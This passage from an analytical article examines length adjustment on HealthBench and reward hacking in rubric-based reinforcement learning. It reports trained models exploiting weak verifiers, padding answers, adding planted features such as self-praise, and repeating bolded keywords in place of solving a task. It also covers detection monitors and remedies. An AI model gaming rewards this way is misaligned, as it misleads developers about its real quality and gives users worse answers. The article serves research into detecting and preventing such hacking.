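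Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built *HealthBench Professional*, a benchmark of 525 tasks, from physicians' conversations with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The conversations cover medical consultations, documentation and research. At least three physicians worked on each rubric. About a third of the tasks come from physicians who deliberately tried to make the model fail.

The next table combines the results from the GPT-5.5 card with those for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July 2026 flagship, from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026).

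| Model | HealthBench, raw | Average length | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Average length | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
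| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |

For GPT-5.1 on HealthBench, the penalty is 2.99 × (4,222 − 2,000)/500, or about 13.3 points, which moves it from the highest raw score to the lowest adjusted score. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest raw score and the second-highest adjusted score. On HealthBench Professional, Sol ranks first on both raw and adjusted scores.

### How much of the length effect is bias?

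OpenAI estimated the slope k experimentally, by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. The slope therefore can't arise merely because better models happen to write more or because harder questions need longer answers, which is an advantage over the regressions used by AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.

But a higher verbosity setting adds content as well as words, so the experiment still estimates b₁ + c, in the opening section's notation, where c is the value of the added content. On a rubric, much of the slope is probably c, because a judge that applies the criteria properly gives no points for words that meet none of them.

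OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide deck reviewing the benchmark for clinicians, reports that raising verbosity from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 raw points. The penalty for 1,300 characters is 1.47 × 2.6, or 3.8 points, which cancels nearly all of the gain. By this rough estimate, an OpenAI model that writes more and meets additional criteria at the usual rate gets almost no credit for them, even if the physicians considered them important.

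The adjusted score measures how well a model does relative to what OpenAI's models would typically gain from responses of the same length. This is reasonable if readers' time is limited, but it isn't the same as removing bias. Treating a longer answer as no better than a shorter one, even when it meets more of the physicians' criteria, is a judgment about what readers need.

Better content can still raise the adjusted score. OpenMFM reports that increasing GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from lowest to highest added 5.6 to 7.3 points, depending on verbosity, and that longer answers did not account for the gain.

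OpenAI publishes raw scores and average lengths, so readers can test how much a conclusion depends on the length penalty k. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 scored 1.1 raw points more than GPT-5 and wrote 1,318 more characters on average. GPT-5 scores higher after adjustment if the penalty is above 0.42 points per 500 characters. That threshold is about a seventh of OpenAI's figure, so the result holds even if most of the length effect is real quality.

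The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard is more sensitive to the size of the length penalty. The raw score fell from 33.8 to 31.1 while the average answer shrank from 2,289 characters to 1,751. After adjustment for length, the score rose from 31.5 to 33.1, which OpenAI describes as an improvement. The two models would tie at a penalty of about 2.5 points per 500 characters, roughly two-thirds of the 3.92 that OpenAI deducts. If the fair penalty is below about 2.5 points, Sol did worse than GPT-5.5.

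The adjusted gain of 1.6 points could also be partly due to chance. Inspect Evals found standard errors of about two points on samples of 250 conversations from this set, which implies about one point for all 1,000. Sol's gain on HealthBench Professional doesn't need this caveat, because its answers there were both shorter and better on the raw score.

Extra length brings 2.99 points on the full HealthBench but only 0.20 on the Consensus version. A rubric restricted to the essentials leaves little to gain from covering more topics, so its designers have less need to correct for length afterwards. But the six models in the table all score between 94.4 and 96.3 on Consensus after adjustment, which makes it nearly useless for ranking them. This ceiling may also explain some of why length brings so little on Consensus, because a model that already meets 95% of the criteria has few left to meet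 by writing more.

### Comparing companies

Use of OpenAI's formula is spreading beyond the company's own system cards. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes HealthBench Professional and reports its length-adjusted score. The formula makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but OpenAI estimated k from its own models. The penalty would be too small for a model that gains more from each extra paragraph than OpenAI's models do, and too large for one that gains less.

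Anthropic's system cards also contain HealthBench results. LLM Reference, which tracks benchmark scores, labels OpenAI's HealthBench Professional result as not comparable with Anthropic's but gives no reason. A comparison would require the same grader, benchmark version and length formula, because a difference in any of these could change scores by more than the gap between two models. OpenAI recomputed its older models' scores in April because it had updated its implementation.

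In Inspect Evals' reruns on 250 conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% on HealthBench Hard, compared with 2% in the original paper. On the full benchmark, o3 scored 50.5% instead of 60%. The smaller sample can't explain an 18-point difference when the standard error is about two points, though changes in model settings may have contributed. Because one score rose and the other fell, no constant correction would make the two sets of results match.

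Task selection can also skew comparisons between models. Soskin Hicks and colleagues enriched HealthBench Professional about 3.5-fold for tasks that were difficult for recent OpenAI models. This leaves room for future models to improve, but it can put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against a competitor's model that does poorly on different tasks.

### Short answers and brief guesses

A straight-line adjustment creates new ways to gain points because it gives short answers a bonus. If the formula has no lower limit, an empty reply that met no criteria would get 12 points on HealthBench and nearly 16 on HealthBench Hard. A model that replied with almost nothing to every question would still score far below an ordinary model. But a developer could train a model to be extremely brief on the kinds of questions where it would otherwise probably earn fewer than 16 points. This is a milder version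 of the truncation trick on AlpacaEval.

The penalty discourages long speculative passages. The speculative paragraph described earlier adds an average of 0.6 points out of 22, or 2.7 percentage points. At 400 characters, the HealthBench penalty is 2.4 points, which leaves a net gain of only about 0.3. If the model compresses the same guess into 150 characters, the penalty falls to 0.9 points and the net gain rises to about 1.8. The adjusted score therefore favors answers that mention many possible criteria in as few words as possible. Such an answer might suit a clinician who knows the terms, but a frightened patient could need the explanation that the model cut.

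OpenAI states that its models' prompts don't mention the penalty. That rules out one simple kind of gaming, but a developer can still see which answer lengths score best and train the next model to produce them. OpenAI's models were already giving shorter answers on HealthBench before OpenAI published adjusted scores, from 4,222 characters for GPT-5.1 to 2,275 for GPT-5.4, so the trend is not evidence that OpenAI trained for the new metric.

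## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores

HealthBench uses rubrics to evaluate models that have finished training. Developers also use rubrics during training to compute the reward for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. As with rewards based on reference answers, training then reinforces the grader's mistakes along with its correct verdicts.

### From a rubric to a reward

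Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for one answer as

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ|wₖ|.

Criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The verifier, a language model, sets gₖ to 1 if it labels the criterion as holding and to 0 otherwise. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights, and the denominator sums over all criteria. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

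Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right dose of a medicine, 3 for a warning about a side effect, and −2 for an invented source. An answer that states the right dose, omits the warning and invents no source gets (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If it adds a vague remark about side effects and the verifier accepts that as the warning, the reward rises to 1.0.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to the same prompt, here 16. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. If 15 answers score 0.7 and the one with the vague remark scores 1.0, that answer gets +3.9 and the others get −0.26 each. The results would be the same if the vague remark raised the score by only 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size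 of the gap. When the answers are otherwise equally good, a very small unearned credit can therefore determine what the model learns.

### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. For evaluation, a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but the model never trained on the panel's verdicts.

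Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check. They define the exploitation rate as the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

| Domain and verifier | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | Wrong acceptances before training (% of all verdicts) | New credits the whole panel rejected (%) |
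|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak | 82.9 | 10.3 | 39 → 65 |
| Medical, strong | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8 | 19.8 | 63 → 75 |
| Science, strong | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19–28, no upward trend |

A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. Before training, about one in ten of the weak medical verifier's verdicts was a wrong acceptance, but at the first check about four in ten of its new credits were wrong. An answer can gain a credit by improving or by misleading the verifier, so errors make up a much larger share of changed verdicts than of all verdicts.

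The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise without any new exploitation. As the model runs out of real improvements, mistakes will make up more of the remaining new credits. The panel's scores give clearer evidence of harm. In the weak medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising. On HealthBench, which the model hadn't trained on, its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 at step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier scored 31.6 at step 450. Training with a weak verifier still improved the model overall, at least as measured by rubrics, but much of the later training was wasted or harmful.

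Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also exploited the weak verifier. Their exploitation rates again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. But all three model sizes are small by 2026 standards, and each configuration was trained only once.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts using macro-F1, which averages the accuracy on passes and on fails, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5, the strong verifier 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Since the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the 15–21% of its credits that the panel rejected in the medical run may have been correct. The large gap between the weak and strong runs is more convincing than either run's exact rate.

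### How verifiers give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and classify 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. They found three main types, about equally common. One criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The answer says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass but doesn't mention dilution, and the verifier accepts half of the requirement as the whole.
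- **Treating something implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The answer says that mild anemia is normal in pregnancy. The verifier infers the explanation and credits the answer with having given it.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that blood volume rises in pregnancy, which is on the right topic but is a different claim.

The grading instructions told the verifier to reject an answer if any part of a criterion was unmet, so clearer wording alone may not prevent the first type of error. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect a general difficulty of checking rubrics. That is plausible, but the same models labeled all the cases, and consistent biases in their labeling could make the proportions look more alike than they are.

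All three errors reward an answer that touches on many topics, so they weaken a rubric's protection against padding.

### Knowing when to stop

The weak verifier's reward was highest at or near the end of training in both domains, so a developer who tracked only that reward would have seen no reason to stop earlier. Checking against the panel would have shown when to stop, but each check requires three frontier-model verdicts per criterion.

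Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no grader. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sample ten answers per prompt, and measure how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric and without it. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = average of [log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, C)],

where π is the model's probability, y an answer, x the prompt, C the rubric, and both logarithms are averages per token. The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the model learns to write, without being shown the rubric, the answers it would write with the rubric in front of it.

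Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. For the weak medical verifier, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for training to the end. Both losses are small, but the gap would matter more as a stopping signal in a run that collapses, as some do. It can't detect anything the rubric leaves out, because it measures how closely the model approaches answers written to satisfy that rubric.

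### When the rubric itself is the problem

Even with a perfect verifier, a model could raise its reward in ways that make its answers worse, because a rubric lists only some of the things readers care about. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained under the strong verifier. The three panel models judged pairs of answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it.

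The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
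| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A stronger verifier reduced the decline in GPT-5.4's ratings but did not prevent it. The overall decline was 2.26 points with the weak medical verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the corresponding declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

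The proposed cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depends on the absence of errors or other faults. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention more easily than all the ways it could be bloated or misleading.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. "Usually between 1 and 4, most often at 2 to 3" answers the question. But the rubric has 16 criteria, including ones that require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and at least two uses of each of two technical names for the injury. The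 one-sentence answer would meet about four of the 16, two of which require a brief and focused reply. Even a verifier that applied this rubric perfectly would reward length and formatting, because the criteria call for them.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. When responses to the same prompt were compared across stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but those that met more absence criteria did not (−0.01).

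Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance, which would have tested the explanation directly. Models may also grow verbose under rubric training for other reasons, such as the verifier's imprecise matching.

On HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, the model's raw score rose by 9.6 points while its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's length adjustment would deduct about 8.2 points for that growth, which suggests that a model would typically gain most of this improvement by writing longer answers.

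### Do the judges without a rubric prefer short answers?

Removing the rubric doesn't make a judge neutral. In the rubric-free comparison, the judge must rate five qualities before giving an overall score. One is conciseness, and padding also lowers the relevance rating. The judge is also told to score an answer with many items and several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one.

Even the scale for factual correctness favors short answers, because it is based on the number of false claims rather than their share. An answer with one or two false claims gets a rating of 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. An answer with one false claim out of 10 would therefore get about 5, while one with three out of 30 would get about 3, although both have an error rate of 10%.

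This probably explains part of the fall in factual correctness. Meeting more presence criteria correlated with more false claims (0.20) but not with a higher error rate (−0.01). The trained model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Counting mistakes is defensible in medicine, where a patient might act on any one of them. But a lower rating on this scale doesn't show that the model's individual claims became less reliable.

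Length can't fully explain the preference for the original model. Answers grew to 2.8 times their original length in the strong medical run and 2.4 times in the weak science run, yet the overall rating fell further in the science run. Something besides length made the science answers worse, most likely the weak verifier's mistakes.

The judges were also much less one-sided on HealthBench prompts, where answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length. By majority vote, they preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts that produced a clear winner both with and without the rubric. The finding that rubric scores and overall quality can move in opposite directions seems sound, since the judges rated the trained answers lower on relevance as well as conciseness. The 78.4% figure depends heavily on how much weight the prompt gives to brevity. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people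 compare the trained model's answers with the original's. Blind comparisons by physicians, including some between answers of similar length, would show how far readers share the judges' preference.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

It is hard to tell in an ordinary training run which of a judge's preferences the model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by adding a bias of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

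J_biased = J_clean + α·b.

J_clean is the judge's ordinary rubric score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The researchers record J_clean and the bonus separately, so they can see when the model begins to earn the bonus without improving J_clean.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and on HealthBench, each with four biases: specific words, blessings, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. For each run, they defined onset as the step by which the gap between biased and clean reward had grown and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these two changes and used the most frequent onset.

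The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It never learned to use the blessing phrases in instruction following or the format in health, perhaps because it hardly ever produced them by chance.

To explain the differences in timing, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. The last column of the table gives the trained model's score on a related benchmark. The number in brackets is the score after training without a planted bias.

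| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score (no planted bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Health, specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| Instructions, specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 (47.4) |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 (33.3) |

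Wang and colleagues conclude that models exploit a bias earliest when the feature it rewards occurs alongside real success. When good answers happen to contain a certain word, training reinforces the word along with whatever made the answers good. The pattern held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

The odds ratios support a slightly weaker claim, that a feature which tends to appear in bad answers takes longer to exploit. The three features with early onsets had ratios close to 1, so they were roughly unrelated to success, while self-praise was clearly more common in failures. None of the features was strongly associated with good answers, so the experiment can't show how quickly a model would exploit one that was. Six runs are also too few to distinguish this explanation from simpler ones, such as how often each feature appeared at the start.

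The biases that took longest to emerge did the most damage. Self-praise lowered the model's scores by 11.3 points on HealthBench and 9.6 on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with training without the bias. A developer who checks for reward hacking only in the first few hundred steps could miss the most harmful bias.

CHERRL didn't test a preference for length, but its results suggest that a model would discover one early, because longer answers are often better. A bonus of 0.5 is also very large, given that the researchers count any clean score above 0.5 as success. Real judges' biases are probably smaller and overlap with one another.

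Once the model had discovered a bias, every rewarded feature except the format spread quickly. Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Longer answers, headings and friendly phrases are easy for current models to produce, so difficulty won't slow their spread.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the step where hacking begins, without seeing the clean score. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Monitors that read answers one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six, because a stylistic habit is hard to notice without comparing early and late answers. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise false alarms.

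### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria each time the model trains on a prompt. All 16 answers to the prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. With mₖ equal to 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

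R̃ = Σ mₖwₖgₖ / Σ mₖwₖ.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained models' answers on two benchmarks with other rubrics. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench Hard, peak | HealthBench Hard, late average | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late average |
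|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about academic research, the score without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it still fell 16.4 points. GPT-4o-mini also still credited 29.5% of the criteria that the stronger judge rejected, compared with 37.3% without dropout.

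Stopping early would have worked better than dropout. The model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5 around step 200, 10 points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is useful mainly to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed. Periodic checks by a stronger judge can show when it has passed, and the self-internalization gap may too, though nobody has combined that measure with dropout.

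The smaller gains could be due to chance, including all the medical gains, none of which exceeds 3 points. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half of the criteria dropped. One run had a late average of 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points for the largest model are easier to believe.

Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways, and independent dropout usually leaves at least one copy in place. If two criteria are duplicates and each drops out half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears half the time. The paper reports further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain compares only the later of two runs for each method, where block dropout scored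 25.9 and independent dropout 23.1. In the earlier runs, independent dropout did better, 26.2 to 25.1.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the 16 answers differed. This gave a late average of 27.0, below the 28.2 for training without any remedy. They suspect that the extra weight puts more pressure on the criteria the model is learning to game. Dropping 60% of the criteria also did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining ones covered too little of the task.

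Dropout can't add a criterion the rubric lacks. On average, it rewards the same content as the full rubric, and the stronger judge also graded with a rubric. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether dropout makes answers more concise or more pleasant to read.

### Repairing rubrics before training

A more direct way to deal with omissions is to look for them in advance. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The system, RubricArmor, accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses points and the other valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

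In one example, the user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia gets full marks until the repaired rubric adds a check on that claim.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Scoring with rubrics written in a single step identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. Most of the improvement depended on having the attacker write actual bad answers, since accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects. The repaired rubrics also stayed short, averaging 4.66 criteria on one group of test sets, up from 4.36. A model therefore has less to gain from covering everything than with RubricHub's rubrics, which average about 30 criteria in medicine.

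The team then trained three small models on each kind of rubric, using 2,000 real user requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlpacaEval win rates changed as follows.

| Training | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| Rubrics written in one step | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| Best competing rubrics | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| Repaired rubrics | 39.6 | 33.6 |

The team reads the repaired rubrics' lead after length control as indirect evidence that repair reduces reward hacking. Repair does seem to help, but the raw win rate rose by 11.9 points and the length-controlled rate by only 4.7, so much of the gain appears to go along with longer answers. Their 1.7-point lead over the best competing rubrics is within the range of chance for 805 instructions, although the repaired rubrics had the highest length-controlled win rate for all three models.

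Unlike the experiments on verifiers and dropout, *Rubric Armor* doesn't track a training reward against stronger judges over time, so it doesn't directly measure how much hacking remained. The attacks also depend on which defects the quality judge marks as serious. If that judge favors long, heavily formatted answers, it won't confirm padding as a defect, and the repaired rubric will still allow it.

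### Negative criteria and changing rubrics

If rubrics reward content too readily, one remedy is to add criteria that deduct points for false claims, repetition or irrelevant material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step but didn't test it. Their figures indicate that giving more weight to the existing absence criteria would not be enough. At the original weights, the change in presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the rubric score (0.902 × 14.9), while the change in absence criteria subtracted less than 0.2. If the two groups had carried equal weight, the same change in behavior would still have raised the score by about 6.5 points. A model trained on other weights would behave differently. But scores on the absence criteria barely fell, while judges without a rubric found a large decline, so these criteria must have missed most of what went wrong.

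Someone would have to write new negative criteria describing those faults, and the verifier would have to recognize them. Yang and colleagues cite the work of writing criteria as a reason to prefer dropout, which leaves the rubric unchanged. A length penalty, such as the fixed deduction per character that Huang and colleagues tried on reward-model scores, would take less work. It would discourage padding but not short false claims.

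Developers can also revise the rubric during training, adding criteria as new faults appear in the model's answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several such systems. Revising the rubric during training can address shortcuts that nobody foresaw, which neither repair before training nor a fixed list of penalties can do. But Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the model change together, the criteria can drift and the two can reinforce each other's errors. The experiments of Mahmoud, Wang and both Yang teams did not compare fixed rubrics with ones revised during training, so they don't show how much revision helps. A developer who revises the rubric would still need an evaluation that stays the same throughout, because a rising score may only mean that the rubric has become easier.

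## Tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, an evaluator can replace the judge with a program that compares a number with the correct one, tests code or counts words. A program that checks answers about the boiling point of water on Mount Everest gives 70 °C the same mark whether it comes in one sentence or under three headings. In the opening section's notation, b₁ and b₂ are zero for every style feature the program doesn't use, including features nobody has thought of, which regression and matching can't control for.

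Checks run by a program can fall short in three ways. The check may be wrong, failing good answers or passing bad ones. A model may pass the check without doing the task. The check may also cover only part of what users want, so a model can do the task, pass, and still give an answer that no user would choose. Each problem needs a different fix. For example, correcting a faulty test does not make it measure a quality it was never meant to cover.

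### When format decides the result

Before a program can check an answer, it has to find the answer in the response. Suppose a question asks for the boiling point of water at a certain altitude, and the program reads the last number in the response. "Water boils there at about 70 °C" passes, but a longer response that gives the same temperature and adds that pasta needs 25% more time fails, because the program reads 25. Requiring a fixed format for the final answer avoids this problem, but then a correct answer in another format fails.

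Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured a similar effect in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words" or "use no commas". If the user asks for an email ending with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model bolds that sentence, a simple text comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type.

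Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the response with the bold and italic markers, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these removed. The response passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. GPT-4 followed all the instructions in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.1% and 47.0%.

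Formatting and polite openings therefore lower these models' scores by at most two to four points. The true effect is probably smaller, because loose scoring also passes some wrong answers. For example, a 105-word answer to a prompt with a 100-word limit passes if removing its eight-word opening line leaves 97 words.

### From IFEval to IFBench

Many of IFEval's 25 instruction types concern style, such as the number of words, bullet points or highlighted sections. But a long answer earns credit for its length only when the prompt asks for length, so a model can't raise its score by making every answer longer.

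However, the program checks very little of the answer. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so an answer that names the wrong person can still pass.

IFEval also became too easy. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models had learned to follow precise instructions in general. It adds 58 new constraints to 300 real user prompts that WildChat had held back from release. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires words that start with successive letters of the alphabet.

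Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. A DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 8B scored 25.5%, compared with 81.1% on IFEval.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit IFEval's small set of constraints. But they also chose the new constraints to be difficult, so the drop in scores reflects both overfitting and harder tasks. They isolated narrow learning better in another experiment, where they trained models on IFEval's own constraints but with different numbers from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

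The best models have since improved a great deal. The top score on *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is 83.3%, for Grok 4.3. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar constraints, because the IFBench team released its code and 29 further constraints for training.

The ranking also differs from more general ones. Ai2, which created IFBench, reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54% and 59%, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explains that precise instruction following is a narrow skill that rarely improves when models are trained for coding or tool use. A low score therefore shows that a model often breaks unusual constraints, but is weak evidence about the model's other answers.

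### Training on the constraints

A program that checks a constraint can also supply a reward for training. Pyatkin and colleagues attached up to six constraints to each training prompt and rewarded the model for those it met, using GRPO, the training method from the rubric experiments. The table shows the Tülu model's scores before and after this training, including GSM8K, which tests mathematics, and MMLU, which tests knowledge.

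| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Training raised the IFBench score by 19 points although none of the training constraints appear in IFBench, so the model learned something general. But its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. The paper says the training "slightly harms" other evaluations, which is fair for GSM8K and MMLU but not for AlpacaEval.

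Part of this loss may come from changes in presentation that lowered the scores given by AlpacaEval's judge. Earlier DPO training had raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, and the constraint training reversed more than half of that gain while hardly affecting mathematics or knowledge. But the content of the answers also got worse in some cases. One prompt asks for the price cut that would maximize a flower shop's profit, in an answer with at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

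Here the model used length and bold type to meet the constraints without doing the task. Even a careless human judge would notice that the response contains no answer, but a program that counts words and asterisks can't detect this. So when a prompt asks for a style feature, a program can be even more likely than a judge to reward that feature regardless of content.

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts without showing it the constraints. It rated the original model's answers higher on both. This is weaker evidence of harm than the AlpacaEval result, because an answer that follows an instruction to write every third word in French will look bad to a judge that hasn't been given the instruction.

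### Tests that reject correct code

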